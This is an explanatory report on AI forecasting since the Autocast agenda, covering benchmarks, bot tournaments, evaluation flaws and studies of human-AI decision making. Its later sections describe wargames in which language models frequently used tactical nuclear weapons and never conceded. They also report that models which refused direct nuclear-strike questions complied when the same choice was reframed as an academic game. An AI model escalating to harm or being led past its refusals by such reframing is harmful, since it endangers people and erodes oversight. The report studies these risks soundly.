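The purpose Zou and colleagues state for Autocast is much broader than anything they measured. In the overview of their x-risk sheet, they say the work could help settle factual questions that influence policy, which would better prepare humanity for the turbulence AI systems create as they rapidly reshape society. The intended users include legislatures, regulators, industry associations and company managers. They add that the human forecasts in the dataset aren't necessary, because a system could learn from outcomes alone, and that such systems could eventually become much faster and more reliable than people.

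No official or manager took part in the experiments, and nobody had to make a decision after receiving a forecast. There would have been little point in testing this when the best accuracy was 65%. The rest of the argument assumes accurate forecasts, and Autocast found that accuracy was too low to support it.

### The prize competition

The team then offered $625,000 in prizes to attract other researchers. The fifth issue of the ML Safety Newsletter advertised the competition under the heading "Improve Institutional Decision-Making with ML", and the *Forecasting Newsletter* also publicised it to forecasters. A $100,000 warm-up round was due to end on 10 February 2023. The organisers opened it on 14 September 2022 and ranked each team by its best submission on the combined score (Autocast, 2022).

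The timetable soon slipped. On 31 December 2022 the participant hrosspet (2022) pointed out in *Competition deadline changed* that the competition's website now gave 16 June 2023 as the end of the warm-up, and asked the organisers to announce such changes on the forum and by email. In February another participant called the handling of the change disrespectful, given the work many entrants had already put in. The competition page gives a third date, 17 April 2023, as the end.

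The same participant had also asked where the prize money came from. According to *Source of funding* (hrosspet, 2022), the competition's website named the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that Hendrycks directs. The worry was that the Center's money might come from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. The American Bankruptcy Institute (2023) reported that the staff of FTX's charitable Future Fund resigned that day and said they were unlikely to honour their commitments, and that some recipients later tried to repay their grants before a court could order them to. Winners might likewise have had to return any prize money that came from FTX.

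The organisers replied on 10 January 2023. They were still waiting for a funding decision from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, which might want to turn the contest into a NeurIPS 2023 competition. If it declined, the Center would pay for "the 125K round". The newsletter's figure was $100,000, so it is unclear whether they meant the warm-up. They did not answer the question about FTX, but promised an update on the website.

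No known public record shows a main round, a winner or a payment. The competition page lists the warm-up phase and the end date but nothing after them. The organisers may have paid some prizes privately, but the $625,000 is the amount they offered and can't be counted as spending on forecasting research.

It is also unclear why the money was in doubt. A reply under *Prizes for ML Safety Benchmark Ideas* confirms that FTX's collapse ended another contest, which sought ideas for safety benchmarks. The timing suggests that the collapse may also have affected Autocast's funding, but nothing public ties its prizes to FTX. Schmidt Sciences sponsored the $250,000 contest for safety benchmarks that the Center announced in its *SafeBench Competition Announcement* (2024).

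The competition is poor evidence on whether ML researchers wanted to work on forecasting, because a shifting deadline and an uncertain prize would have put people off any contest. Some researchers clearly did want to, since they complained about wasted effort.

### The strand in the group's teaching material

Epistemics stayed on the group's list of problems. ML Safety, the website of the research community that grew up around the agenda, divided the field into the same four areas and listed "ML for Improved Epistemics" under systemic safety, beside cyberdefence and cooperative AI. The ML Safety Newsletter referred readers who wanted to learn about the four areas to an online ML Safety course. The newsletter issue that advertised the forecasting prize defined systemic safety in one sentence, with cyberattacks as the only example.

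Hendrycks's later textbook, the AI Safety Book, also gives other dangers more prominence. The summary of its *Systemic Safety* section lists cyberattacks and engineered pandemics as risks that AI research could help with, and the model answer to the first review question adds disinformation. The last of the three review questions is about how AI might improve forecasts. Its answer includes both halves of the 2021 proposal: AI could combine information from many sources into more accurate predictions, and it could prompt forecasters to consider questions and risks they had overlooked. But the summary and the questions mention neither political leaders nor military command, the intended users of these tools in the 2021 agenda.

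The group did return to forecasting. In March 2024 the AI Safety Newsletter's *Measuring and Reducing Hazardous Knowledge in LLMs* included an item on forecasting with large language models. Later that year the Center released its own forecasting bot, and in *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* it proposed that such systems could give policymakers impartial probabilities.

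## How well do models forecast now, and who made them better?

By late 2026 the best AI systems forecast about as accurately as the best people on questions that have clear answers and are settled within a few months. These systems use large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, with added software that searches the news and guides the model through the evidence. In 2022, the accuracy of Zou and colleagues' best model was only about a third of the way from random guessing to the combined forecast of a human crowd.

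### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, runs ForecastBench, a successor to Autocast that uses only questions whose answers nobody knows yet. Software writes some of the questions from data series such as share prices, and others come from forecasting sites and prediction markets, where people bet on events. One asked whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup. ForecastBench compares models with the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, who answered their questions in 2024.

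In October 2025 the best model tested, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081 (lower is better), according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, so the institute projected that they would catch up in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. In April 2026 the superforecasters still had a clear lead on market questions, scoring 80.3 against 75.8 for the nearest AI, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026). On that index, 100 is perfect and always answering 50% earns 50.

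The superforecasters' lead had gone by July, when the institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The gap between the top system, from Cassi AI, and the superforecasters had a *p*-value of 0.41. If the two were equally accurate, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large 41% of the time. The gaps for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had *p*-values of about 0.15. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. A high *p*-value doesn't prove that two forecasters are equally accurate, because there may be too few questions to tell them apart. The institute concluded that the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

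### The Metaculus tournaments

Since 2024, the forecasting site Metaculus has compared bots with its Pro Forecasters, a panel of proven human experts. It combines the forecasts of the ten best bots into one team forecast and those of ten Pros into another, and hides the Pros' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them. Both teams answer the same new questions, so the human baseline stays current.

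The head-to-head score is logarithmic. On a yes-or-no question it is 100 × ln(*b*/*h*), where *b* and *h* are the probabilities that the bots and the human Pros gave to the actual outcome. A score of zero means the teams did equally well. If the Pros gave 70% to an event that occurred and the bots gave 57%, the bots score about −20. If the bots gave 69%, they score about −1.4.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
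|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | *p* = 0.935 against a score of zero |

For a year the bots showed no clear improvement against the Pros, and then they nearly caught up. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, 99 of which the Pros also answered. Metaculus reported that the Pros did better on 64% of the shared questions, but that many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots were ahead on numeric questions (3.47) and behind on multiple-choice questions (−5.02), though only nine questions were multiple-choice.

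The summer result comes from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on 1 December. The average is closer to zero than in spring but less precise, since the *p*-value implies an interval of roughly six points on either side. Individual Pros also remained stronger than individual bots, taking nine of the top ten places in spring and six in summer, including the top four.

### An AI wins the Metaculus Cup

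The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal public forecasting contest with several hundred entrants and questions such as the future price of Brent crude oil. On 5 September 2026 an AI won it for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, as reported in the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Forecasters on Metaculus had put the chance of a bot winning that season at 15%, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten.

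The Cup is weaker evidence than the comparison with the Pros, because its entrants aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters and a season has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a lot. It is more informative about who can build such a system. Jeffrey Liang says he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the winning bot, which beat entries from four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

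### The 2024 pipeline

Most of these systems have the same basic parts as one that Danny Halawi, Fred Zhang, Chen Yueh-Han and Steinhardt, a co-author of the 2021 agenda, built at Berkeley. Their 2024 paper, *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, describes it.

The team collected 5,516 yes-or-no questions from five forecasting platforms and kept 914 for testing, all opened after the models' training text ended. Without access to news, the best of fourteen models, a version of GPT-4, had a Brier score of 0.208 against the crowd's 0.149. The team then improved on this baseline in four steps.

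1. **Search.** A model splits the question into smaller ones and turns them into search queries. For a question about a treaty, it might ask whether the negotiators have met recently and which parliament has to ratify. News services return articles from before the forecast date. A model then rates their relevance, drops the poor ones and summarises the rest.
2. **Reasoning.** The forecasting model receives the question and the summaries, with instructions to restate the question, list reasons for yes and for no, weigh them and name a first probability. It then checks this number for overconfidence and against base rates before giving a final one.
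3. **Fine-tuning.** The team had a model write many such chains of reasoning about older questions and kept those whose forecasts beat the crowd's. Extreme guesses that happened to be right would have passed this filter, so the team also dropped forecasts more than 15 percentage points from the crowd's. It then trained GPT-4 further on what remained.
4. **Averaging.** The system takes several forecasts from the original model and the fine-tuned one and combines them in a mean that gives outliers less weight.

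The full system scored 0.179, closing about half the gap between the bare model and the crowd. Search contributed most. Without fine-tuning, the system scored about 0.19, and without fine-tuning or search it scored about 0.21, almost the same as the bare model. The team tested each question at five dates while it was open, as Autocast's critic had wanted, so the system could not simply look up answers that were nearly public.

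On questions where the crowd's forecast was between 30% and 70%, the system and the crowd both scored about 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Across all questions, an average of the two forecasts that gave the crowd four times the system's weight scored 0.146, slightly better than the crowd alone.

### Training on outcomes, and other methods since

Halawi and colleagues used the crowd to decide which reasoning was worth learning from. Later researchers used the outcomes instead. For example, in *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025), Benjamin Turtel, Danny Franklin and Philipp Schoenegger had a model write several lines of reasoning on each question, used software to rank them by how close their forecasts came to what happened, and trained the model further to favour the better ones. Two small models improved by 7–10%, which brought them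 level with the much larger GPT-4o.

Forecasting sites have a limited supply of resolved questions, and Autocast had fewer than 4,000. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, also from 2025, Nikhil Chandak and colleagues had a language model write tens of thousands of questions from daily news reports. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on these questions matched much larger commercial models on events from May to August 2025. To prevent leakage, they searched a fixed archive of old news instead of the live web.

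Other teams changed how the system processes evidence. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* describes an agent (a model that carries out a task in many steps) that keeps a written summary of its evidence alongside a probability and revises both after each search. This resembles the daily updating of Autocast's temporal model. The paper claims the best result on ForecastBench at the time. Start-ups combine models from different companies, have them debate the answer and buy data that other models can't access. They can also test changes to a model's instructions by giving it only the information available at some past date and checking whether its forecasts improve.

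Much of the agents' advantage comes from how much they can read. The forecaster behind the newsletter Telling the Future, who works with the start-up Preseen and so has a stake in its success, writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that a model can do a week of his research in half an hour. Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one Cup question. He used to think human judgement would keep people ahead, but now believes that people often rely on judgement because proper analysis would take too long. The agents still make mistakes in probability and are sometimes overconfident.

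Averaging in more bots can make a forecast worse. In summer 2026, a team of all 274 Metaculus bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, far below the top ten's −0.26. Averaging cancels errors that point in different directions, but many weak bots probably make the same errors.

### The claim of a superhuman bot in 2024

In September 2024 the Center for AI Safety claimed in *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* that its bot forecast better than the crowd. The bot, called FiveThirtyNine, consisted of GPT-4o, a search tool and a detailed prompt, with no further training. On 177 Metaculus questions it was right 87.7% of the time and the crowd 87.0%. The difference is about one question, so even a flawless test would have shown at most that the bot matched the crowd.

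Halawi ran the Center's published code on 324 other questions, all opened after November 2023. The bot did worse than the crowd, with a Brier score of 0.195 against 0.141, a wider gap than his own team had reported for its system. Forecasters at the start-up FutureSearch suspected leakage, since a search for old articles can return pages with later information. Halawi had built a competing system, but anyone could have repeated his test. His result contradicts the Center's claim. The Metaculus Pros also clearly beat the best bots in three of the four seasons from July 2024 to June 2025.

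The episode matters for the epistemics strand because the Center was among the few organisations to build a forecasting tool as AI safety work. It announced success about two years too early, and its test had the flaws that Autocast was designed to avoid.

### How evaluations mislead

Daniel Paleka and three colleagues catalogued such flaws in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025). Several concern leakage in backtests, which test a model on events that have already happened. One, a version of the flaw that Autocast's critic noticed, is that questions that resolve long before their deadline have usually resolved yes.

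Search engines can also leak information about later events through how they rank results. A search for "January 6" among pages from before 2021 may still favour those about the US Capitol, because the engine now associates the two. A model's official cut-off date is also unreliable if its developer trained it on some later text.

Even a careful backtest leaves doubts about whether a model matches the best human forecasters. The hedge fund Bridgewater reported that its AIA Forecaster scored 0.108 against the superforecasters' 0.111 on two past rounds of ForecastBench. In its review *AI forecasting in 2026*, Metaculus judged this the best-supported claim of parity it examined, but not rigorous enough to rule out leakage or noise. Bridgewater's researchers found leaked information in 1.65% of search results. They also tested the system on 64 markets whose outcomes were still unknown, but acknowledged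 that this was too few to distinguish its accuracy from the market's.

Leaderboards have another weakness when many questions depend on one event. Suppose forty questions all depend on an election that is truly 50–50. A bot that forecasts 50% scores 0.25 on them. A bot that gives the same party a 90% chance each time has a worse expected score of 0.41, but it scores 0.01 if that party wins. In a contest with hundreds of entrants, some overconfident bot will usually have picked the winner, and it may finish above every calibrated one.

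Another problem is that models can score well on ForecastBench by copying the market price. The benchmark gives them the current price for its market questions, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. By 11 August 2026 the benchmark had tested 527 forecasters. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that 442 of them did worse than the price they were given and none did reliably better, though Cassi's system and the median superforecaster came close. Dominus corrected for the number of tests because, at the usual 5% threshold, about 26 of the 527 forecasters would seem to beat the price by luck alone.

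Copying a market's forecast is harmless if the user only wants a good number. But the officials whom the 2021 agenda was meant to help would often ask about matters that nobody is betting on, such as a confidential negotiation. A model that relies on copying would have no forecast to copy in those cases, so its ForecastBench score would overstate its usefulness.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, raises this and other objections in *Not So Fast*. It points out that the superforecasters worked largely alone in 2024 and hardly updated their answers, although research shows that they do better in teams. The human score is also two years old, so a statistical method has to extrapolate it to today's questions. The Forecasting Research Institute accepts that this extrapolation becomes less reliable with time and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment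 has a commercial reason to doubt the models, but its points are sound. They apply less to the Metaculus result, where expert humans answered the same questions as the bots in the same months and both groups' forecasts were pooled.

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 results objected that it was unfair to compare a single model with the median of a group, since a median benefits from averaging. Newer systems average several models, so part of their progress may come from gaining the same benefit.

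Trading profits are an imperfect alternative to benchmarks, though nobody can fake the outcome. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. But people hear more about traders who win than those who lose, and an AI can profit by finding neglected markets faster than people do, even if it judges each one no better than an expert would.

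### What the tests leave out

Nearly all of this evidence concerns questions like "Will X happen by a certain date?", but a government usually wants to know what will happen if it acts. In November 2026 Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reported, from conversations with experts at the Forecasting Research Institute, that about a year earlier AIs had done significantly worse on conditional questions. The experts thought that AIs had since improved but were still behind top superforecasters. Causal questions are harder still, and conditional forecasts do not settle them. The institute is studying them with the strategy game Freeciv, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows.

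Forecasts of AI progress are particularly weak, which is a problem for the argument that good forecasts of a rival's progress would remove a reason for haste. Both people and AIs have repeatedly underestimated how quickly AI would advance. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that an AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year. The usual method of starting from a base rate and adjusting slightly may fail in a field that is changing unusually fast. But the misses may be one large error rather than many separate ones, since progress on different AI tasks tends to happen at the same time.

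Long-range AI forecasts are nearly untested because AI forecasters of this quality haven't existed long enough. It is also unclear how far AI can surpass people. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who are sceptical of claims about imminent superintelligence, predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained human teams at forecasting geopolitical events, because chance limits accuracy and people are already close to that limit. Results up to the end of 2026 are consistent with their view, but they are also consistent with AI passing the human level and continuing to improve.

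### Forecasting and general capability

Hendrycks and Mazeika argued that safety research should improve a safety measure by more than general progress would. Forecasting looks poor by this standard. When ForecastBench launched in 2024, models' Brier scores, where lower is better, had a correlation of about −0.7 with their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. The correlation with the computing power used in training was about as strong. Models that users rated higher, and models trained with more computing power, therefore tended to forecast better.

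Metaculus measures this more directly by giving major models the same prompt and the same type of news search, so differences between them come mostly from the models. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that such models would forecast better than its community by April 2026 and better than its Pros by mid-2027. Metaculus had earlier estimated that specialised software was equivalent to about nine months of progress in the underlying models, and in November 2026 Alexander estimated about six. By these estimates, forecasting specialists have put their users less than a year ahead of what the large AI companies would have delivered anyway.

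Bots already had search and careful prompts in 2024, yet they lost clearly to the Pros in at least one season, which also suggests that better models account for most of the later gain. Among the leading bots, however, specialised software has become more important. A bot that Metaculus built from a standard prompt and OpenAI's o1 model won the Metaculus tournament in early 2025, but none of Metaculus's standard bots made the top ten in spring 2026. After surveying entrants from autumn 2025, Metaculus concluded that design choices matter much more when everyone has access to a leading model.

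Forecasting research may also improve models in general, at least when it involves training them. Chandak and colleagues found that their model became better calibrated on other popular tests too. Zou and colleagues worried about this externality, although better calibration is one of the less dangerous abilities to spread. General progress has improved forecasting much more than forecasting research has improved models in general. This weakens the case for the epistemics strand in a way not reflected in the 2022 ratings, because safety researchers would have gotten most of the improvement in forecasting even if they had ignored it.

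### Who did the work, and why

The companies that built the underlying models probably contributed most to improving forecasts, though that was rarely their aim. The people who worked on forecasting itself had varied reasons.

| Project | Who ran it | Support | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 pipeline | Halawi and colleagues, Berkeley | University research | Informing the decisions of institutions |
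| FiveThirtyNine | Center for AI Safety | The Center's own funds | Safety: impartial probabilities for policymakers |
| ForecastBench | Forecasting Research Institute | Philanthropy, chiefly Open Philanthropy | Measuring AI against expert forecasters |
| Bot tournaments | Metaculus | Prize money; model credits from Anthropic and OpenAI; search from AskNews | Mainly measuring capability, with safety and decision making as uses |
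| AIA Forecaster | Bridgewater | The hedge fund | Investment |
| Cassi, FutureSearch, Mantic, Preseen | Start-ups | Investors and customers | Commerce |

Metaculus has given a mix of reasons for working on AI forecasting. When it launched the tournaments in 2024, with $120,000 in prizes over four quarters, it argued that forecasting tests abilities that are important to understand in AI, and that the test is hard to game because the answers aren't yet known. Its later invitation, *Spring AI Forecasting Benchmark is Starting*, included a parenthetical mention of contributions to AI safety and decision making. By February 2026 the prizes had grown to $175,000 a year, and a Metaculus engineer was describing the benefits for business, finance, marketing and law. In December 2026, on a livestream with the writer Richard Hanania, Metaculus's director of product, Sylvain Chevalier, demonstrated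 a new tool that forecasts any question a user types in. The tool is called Autocast but is unrelated to the 2022 benchmark of the same name.

Much of the bot-building was cheap. Hobbyists built seven of the ten best bots in spring 2026, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*. Anthropic and OpenAI supported part of this work by donating the use of their models, and gained an independent test of them.

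Commercial developers have gone furthest towards the tools that the 2021 agenda described. Toby Shevlane, who used to research extreme risks from AI at Google DeepMind, co-founded Mantic. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reported in October 2026 that Mantic has worked for the British government and supplies a large American company with scenarios for regulation. Shevlane says the most advanced systems can now write their own questions about the future as well as answer them, which is close to the advisory half of the 2021 proposal. Hedge funds are the quickest buyers, because they can profit immediately from better probabilities.

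Academic interest has also moved towards capability. In July 2026 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences, hosted a workshop called *Forecasting as a New Frontier of Intelligence* (2026). The announced speakers included Philip Tetlock, Shevlane and researchers from Bridgewater and Kalshi. None of the six listed topics was safety, though one covered markets and the effects of AI forecasting on society. The organisers recommended forecasting to researchers looking for the next frontier in AI capabilities because they saw it as a core capability of general-purpose AI. In 2022, by contrast, Zou and colleagues had advised safety researchers to avoid forecasting if it proved inseparable from general capability.

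## Do machine forecasts and advice improve people's decisions?

Hendrycks and colleagues wanted forecasts to help leaders make better decisions. But an official who reads an accurate machine forecast may not improve her own estimate. If she does, she may still make the same decision. Even if she decides better, her ministry may carry on as before and never ask for another forecast. Most of the research is about people's estimates, and there is much less on their decisions or on how institutions behave.

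### People forecasting with a language model

In November 2023, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, asked 991 people to forecast six quantities for the end of the year, including the dollar–ruble exchange rate and the number of migrants who would reach Europe across the Mediterranean. Each participant could consult one randomly assigned chatbot. Some got OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo with instructions to reason like a superforecaster. Others got the same model with instructions to be overconfident and ignore base rates. The control group got an older, weaker model instructed not to forecast.

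Participants with the good assistant had 24% less error than the control group, and those with the biased assistant had 28% less. The difference between the two assistants could have been due to chance. One question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, had a large effect on the results. Without it, the good assistant reduced error by 41% and the biased one by 29%.

The biased assistant was designed to give bad advice, yet it helped people a surprising amount. When asked directly, it overestimated the number of migrants by 471%, and the people who used it did hardly better on that question than the control group. But it helped a lot on the number of commercial flights in operation, although its own answer was 46% too high. Most people have no idea whether that number is closer to ten thousand or a million, so even a poor answer rules out wild guesses. An intelligence analyst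 who already knows the rough size of the answer would gain less. Every group in the trial had a chatbot, so the trial shows that a strong model helps more than a weak one, but not how much either helps compared with working alone.

A smaller experiment found the opposite. In *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) showed nearly 300 managers the recent share price of the chip-maker Nvidia and asked them to predict it a month ahead. Half then consulted ChatGPT, and the other half talked to their peers. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and more confident, and their forecasts got worse, while the managers who talked to each other became more cautious and more accurate. However, everyone forecast the same share over the same month, and the optimistic forecasts would have been more accurate if Nvidia's price had jumped. The experiment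 is therefore better evidence about confidence than about accuracy.

*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) is a pilot study of how people use a language model when forecasting. Teams of three forecast ten questions each from the prediction market Polymarket, and every member gave a separate probability. Twelve teams worked without a language model and fourteen had one. Ming afterwards sorted the people with a model by how they had used it, and the table gives their Brier scores (lower is better).

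| Group | People | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 35 | 0.147 |
| Adopted the model's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| Used the model to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 0.317 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 0.038 |
| Average of the four models on their own | – | 0.055 |
| Polymarket price | – | 0.035 |

The people with a model scored about 0.136 on average overall, only slightly better than those without one and much worse than the models alone. Those who used the model to confirm a guess did worse than they would have by answering 50% every time. This is a bad sign for governments, because officials often consult an adviser after taking a position.

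The nine people who reasoned with the model did very well but slightly worse than the market, although Ming claims they matched or exceeded it. They were also more curious and more intellectually humble than the others, and these traits may explain their scores better than their method does. Because people worked in teams, the nine could have come from as few as three teams. Ming presents the findings as preliminary and is preparing a larger trial.

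Ming also ran a side experiment similar to the advisory half of the 2021 proposal. Thirty people worked with a model that asked questions and withheld answers. About 30% of them reasoned back and forth with it, compared with 21% in the main study. But those who would otherwise have copied an answer did no better than people working alone. Users rated their satisfaction at one or two out of ten, so officials who can choose their tools may not choose one like this.

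### Why two forecasters can be no better than one

People and models can only correct each other if they make different mistakes. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, work out how different the mistakes have to be when the person doesn't know exactly how good the model is. Suppose she knows only that the covariance between the model's estimates and the truth is at least δ, and that the covariance between the model's errors and her own is at most γ. Covariance measures how strongly two quantities move together. There is then a way of using the model that is sure to improve her estimates, whichever of the possibilities is true, only if

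γ < δ × Var(*h* | *θ*) / Var(*h*),

where *h* is her own estimate and *θ* is the truth. The fraction is the share of the variation in her estimates that is noise. If her estimates have a correlation of 0.5 with the truth, the share is 1 − 0.5² = 0.75. If the correlation is 0.9, the share is 0.19. A skilled forecaster can therefore tolerate only about a quarter as much shared error as a weak one before the guarantee disappears.

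Byun and Wilder found that people's and language models' errors on real forecasting questions were positively correlated, which is unsurprising because both draw on much the same news. Telling the models to focus on factors others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it.

The difficulty is smaller for someone who knows the model's record. Byun and Wilder show that if she knows exactly how the model's estimates relate to the truth and to her own, any new information in them can help her. This gives an agency a reason to score the model on the agency's own kinds of questions, because a model's record on elections may be a poor guide to its accuracy on troop movements.

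Evidence from business also suggests that combining people's and models' forecasts has limits. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) compared people's and models' predictions of how well new ventures would do. Averaging a person's predictions with a model's never improved on the best model alone, even when the best person was paired with the best model. But the people and models made their predictions separately, so the result doesn't rule out gains from working together. In 2024, Halawi and colleagues found a small gain from combining their system's forecasts with a crowd's, but their system was clearly weaker than the crowd at the time.

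Giving every analyst the same model can also make the group's forecast worse while improving each member's. Suppose ten analysts and the model all make independent errors with a variance of 0.04. An analyst who averages her estimate with the model's halves her error variance to 0.02. But all ten analysts now share the model's errors, which averaging their forecasts can't cancel, so the variance of the group's average rises from 0.004 to 0.011. An agency would do better to collect the ten estimates first and then add the model's as an eleventh, which lowers the variance to about 0.0036. Schoenegger and colleagues looked for this effect in their trial and found no consistent sign of it, perhaps because participants did not follow the chatbot closely enough.

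### Too much trust in the adviser

In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues warned that officials might follow an accurate system even when it was wrong. *Confirmation bias* (2025) measured how far a conversation with a language model moves people's beliefs. After the conversation, the probability participants gave to the model's preferred answer rose from 0.53 to 0.81, while their chance of choosing the correct answer rose only from 0.56 to 0.69. Participants became more accurate on average because they moved further towards the model when it was right, but they also moved towards it when it was wrong.

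Too little trust would also waste a good forecast. In Ming's pilot, even the people who adopted the model's answers scored worse than the weakest of the four models on its own (0.104 against 0.071). A general warning to be sceptical would not solve both problems, because officials need to know on which questions the model is more reliable than they are.

### When a better forecast changes a decision

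A more accurate probability improves a decision only if it changes what the person does. Suppose that staying in an embassy through a coup would do 20 times as much harm as evacuating it. The ambassador should then evacuate whenever the chance of a coup is above 5%. Correcting her estimate from 3% to 8% could save lives, while the much larger correction from 30% to 60% shouldn't change her decision. A Brier score measures overall accuracy, not accuracy near the threshold that matters for the decision.

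*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes a study of real decisions in a bakery, where an AI system that predicted the next day's sales made forecasts more accurate and reduced waste, but total sales fell. One possible reason is that a missed sale can lose more money than an unsold loaf. If a loaf costs €1 to make and sells for €4, an unsold loaf loses €1 and a missed sale loses €3, so the baker earns the most on average by making enough to meet demand on three days out of four. If he instead bakes the amount in an accurate forecast of typical sales, he runs out on about half of all days.

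Governments face a similar problem with warnings of an attack. Missing a real attack would be terrible, but responding to a false alarm could provoke one. If a system reports a single probability, officials have to weigh these dangers under pressure, when they are most likely to misjudge them.

### Models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested models in military crises mostly by letting the models make the decisions. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) put several models into simplified conflicts and found that they tended to escalate.

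In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a two-move wargame between the United States and China. The models and experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. On the rest they differed systematically, in ways that depended on the model. The simulated team's aggressiveness also changed depending on whether the model wrote out a discussion between the players or simply named their actions. The models did not reflect the backgrounds and preferences of individual players, which is a serious gap in an adviser that must distinguish between rival leaders.

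The most detailed simulation is in Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), which used models much more capable than earlier ones. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played against each other as leaders of two nuclear-armed states, in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

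Both sides made nuclear threats in 95% of the games. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare, and a model deliberately chose it only once. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when they were losing. The mildest action they chose was to return to the starting line, which they did 6.9% of the time.

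Payne's tournament is direct evidence on whether good forecasts prevent rash acts, because the models had to forecast before they acted. Their forecasts were often accurate in games without a deadline, where Claude's missed by an average of 85 points on a ladder that reaches 1,000. But the forecasts failed at some critical moments. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games and lost all of them, but under a deadline it used nuclear weapons in every game. Just before GPT-5.2 struck, Gemini twice cited its opponent's habit of backing down. Forecasts based on an opponent's past behaviour are less reliable when the opponent's situation changes.

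The results don't show that a model would advise a president to launch. Every game had a winner, by knockout or by the balance at the end, and a player trying to win may do things that a leader who fears for a real city would not. Payne had no human players for comparison. Deadlines were also tied to particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to separate from that of the story. The 2021 agenda proposed a tool that gives probabilities and raises questions, not one that picks an action, but officials can still ask a capable chatbot what to do.

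People also cannot count on a model to refuse. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several models declined to answer when asked directly about using nuclear weapons, but all nine took part when the same choice was a move in an academic game. The game is about a fictional resource called "oranium", and the researchers changed only the language of the prompt to see whether that alone affects a model's behaviour. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends tests of this kind to proliferation and arms control.

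These simulations give one reason to doubt that advice from models would reduce escalation. A model that forecasts well may still have poor judgement about using force, so a high score on ForecastBench is no evidence that its advice would be restrained. A direct test would give officials or experienced wargamers the same crisis with and without a model to consult, and compare their decisions.

### An AI mediator for groups

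Groups make many important decisions, and some systems help them find agreement without forecasting events. The best known is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues presented in *Science* in 2024. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who studied how people reach agreement through discussion. Participants write their opinions on an issue. One language model drafts possible group statements, and a second predicts how far the participants would endorse each one. The participants then criticise a draft, and the system revises it.

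Tessler and colleagues compared a machine's statements with those of human mediators in a large British study, according to *Habermolt* (2026). *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the machine's statements, which took dissenting views into account as well as the majority's. Equal popularity would have given 50%, so the advantage was real but modest. This comparison measured how much people liked a statement, not whether a group that agreed on it went on to choose a better policy.

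Critics have objected to the aim of building consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports Volpe's argument that Habermas did not think discussion should be steered towards consensus, so a machine that optimises for it may undermine the free exchange it imitates. Palomo Hernández adds that the training data and the method of combining opinions already contain a view of what deliberation is for. The objection to consensus matters in practice in security policy, where a lone dissenter may be the only person to have noticed a danger.

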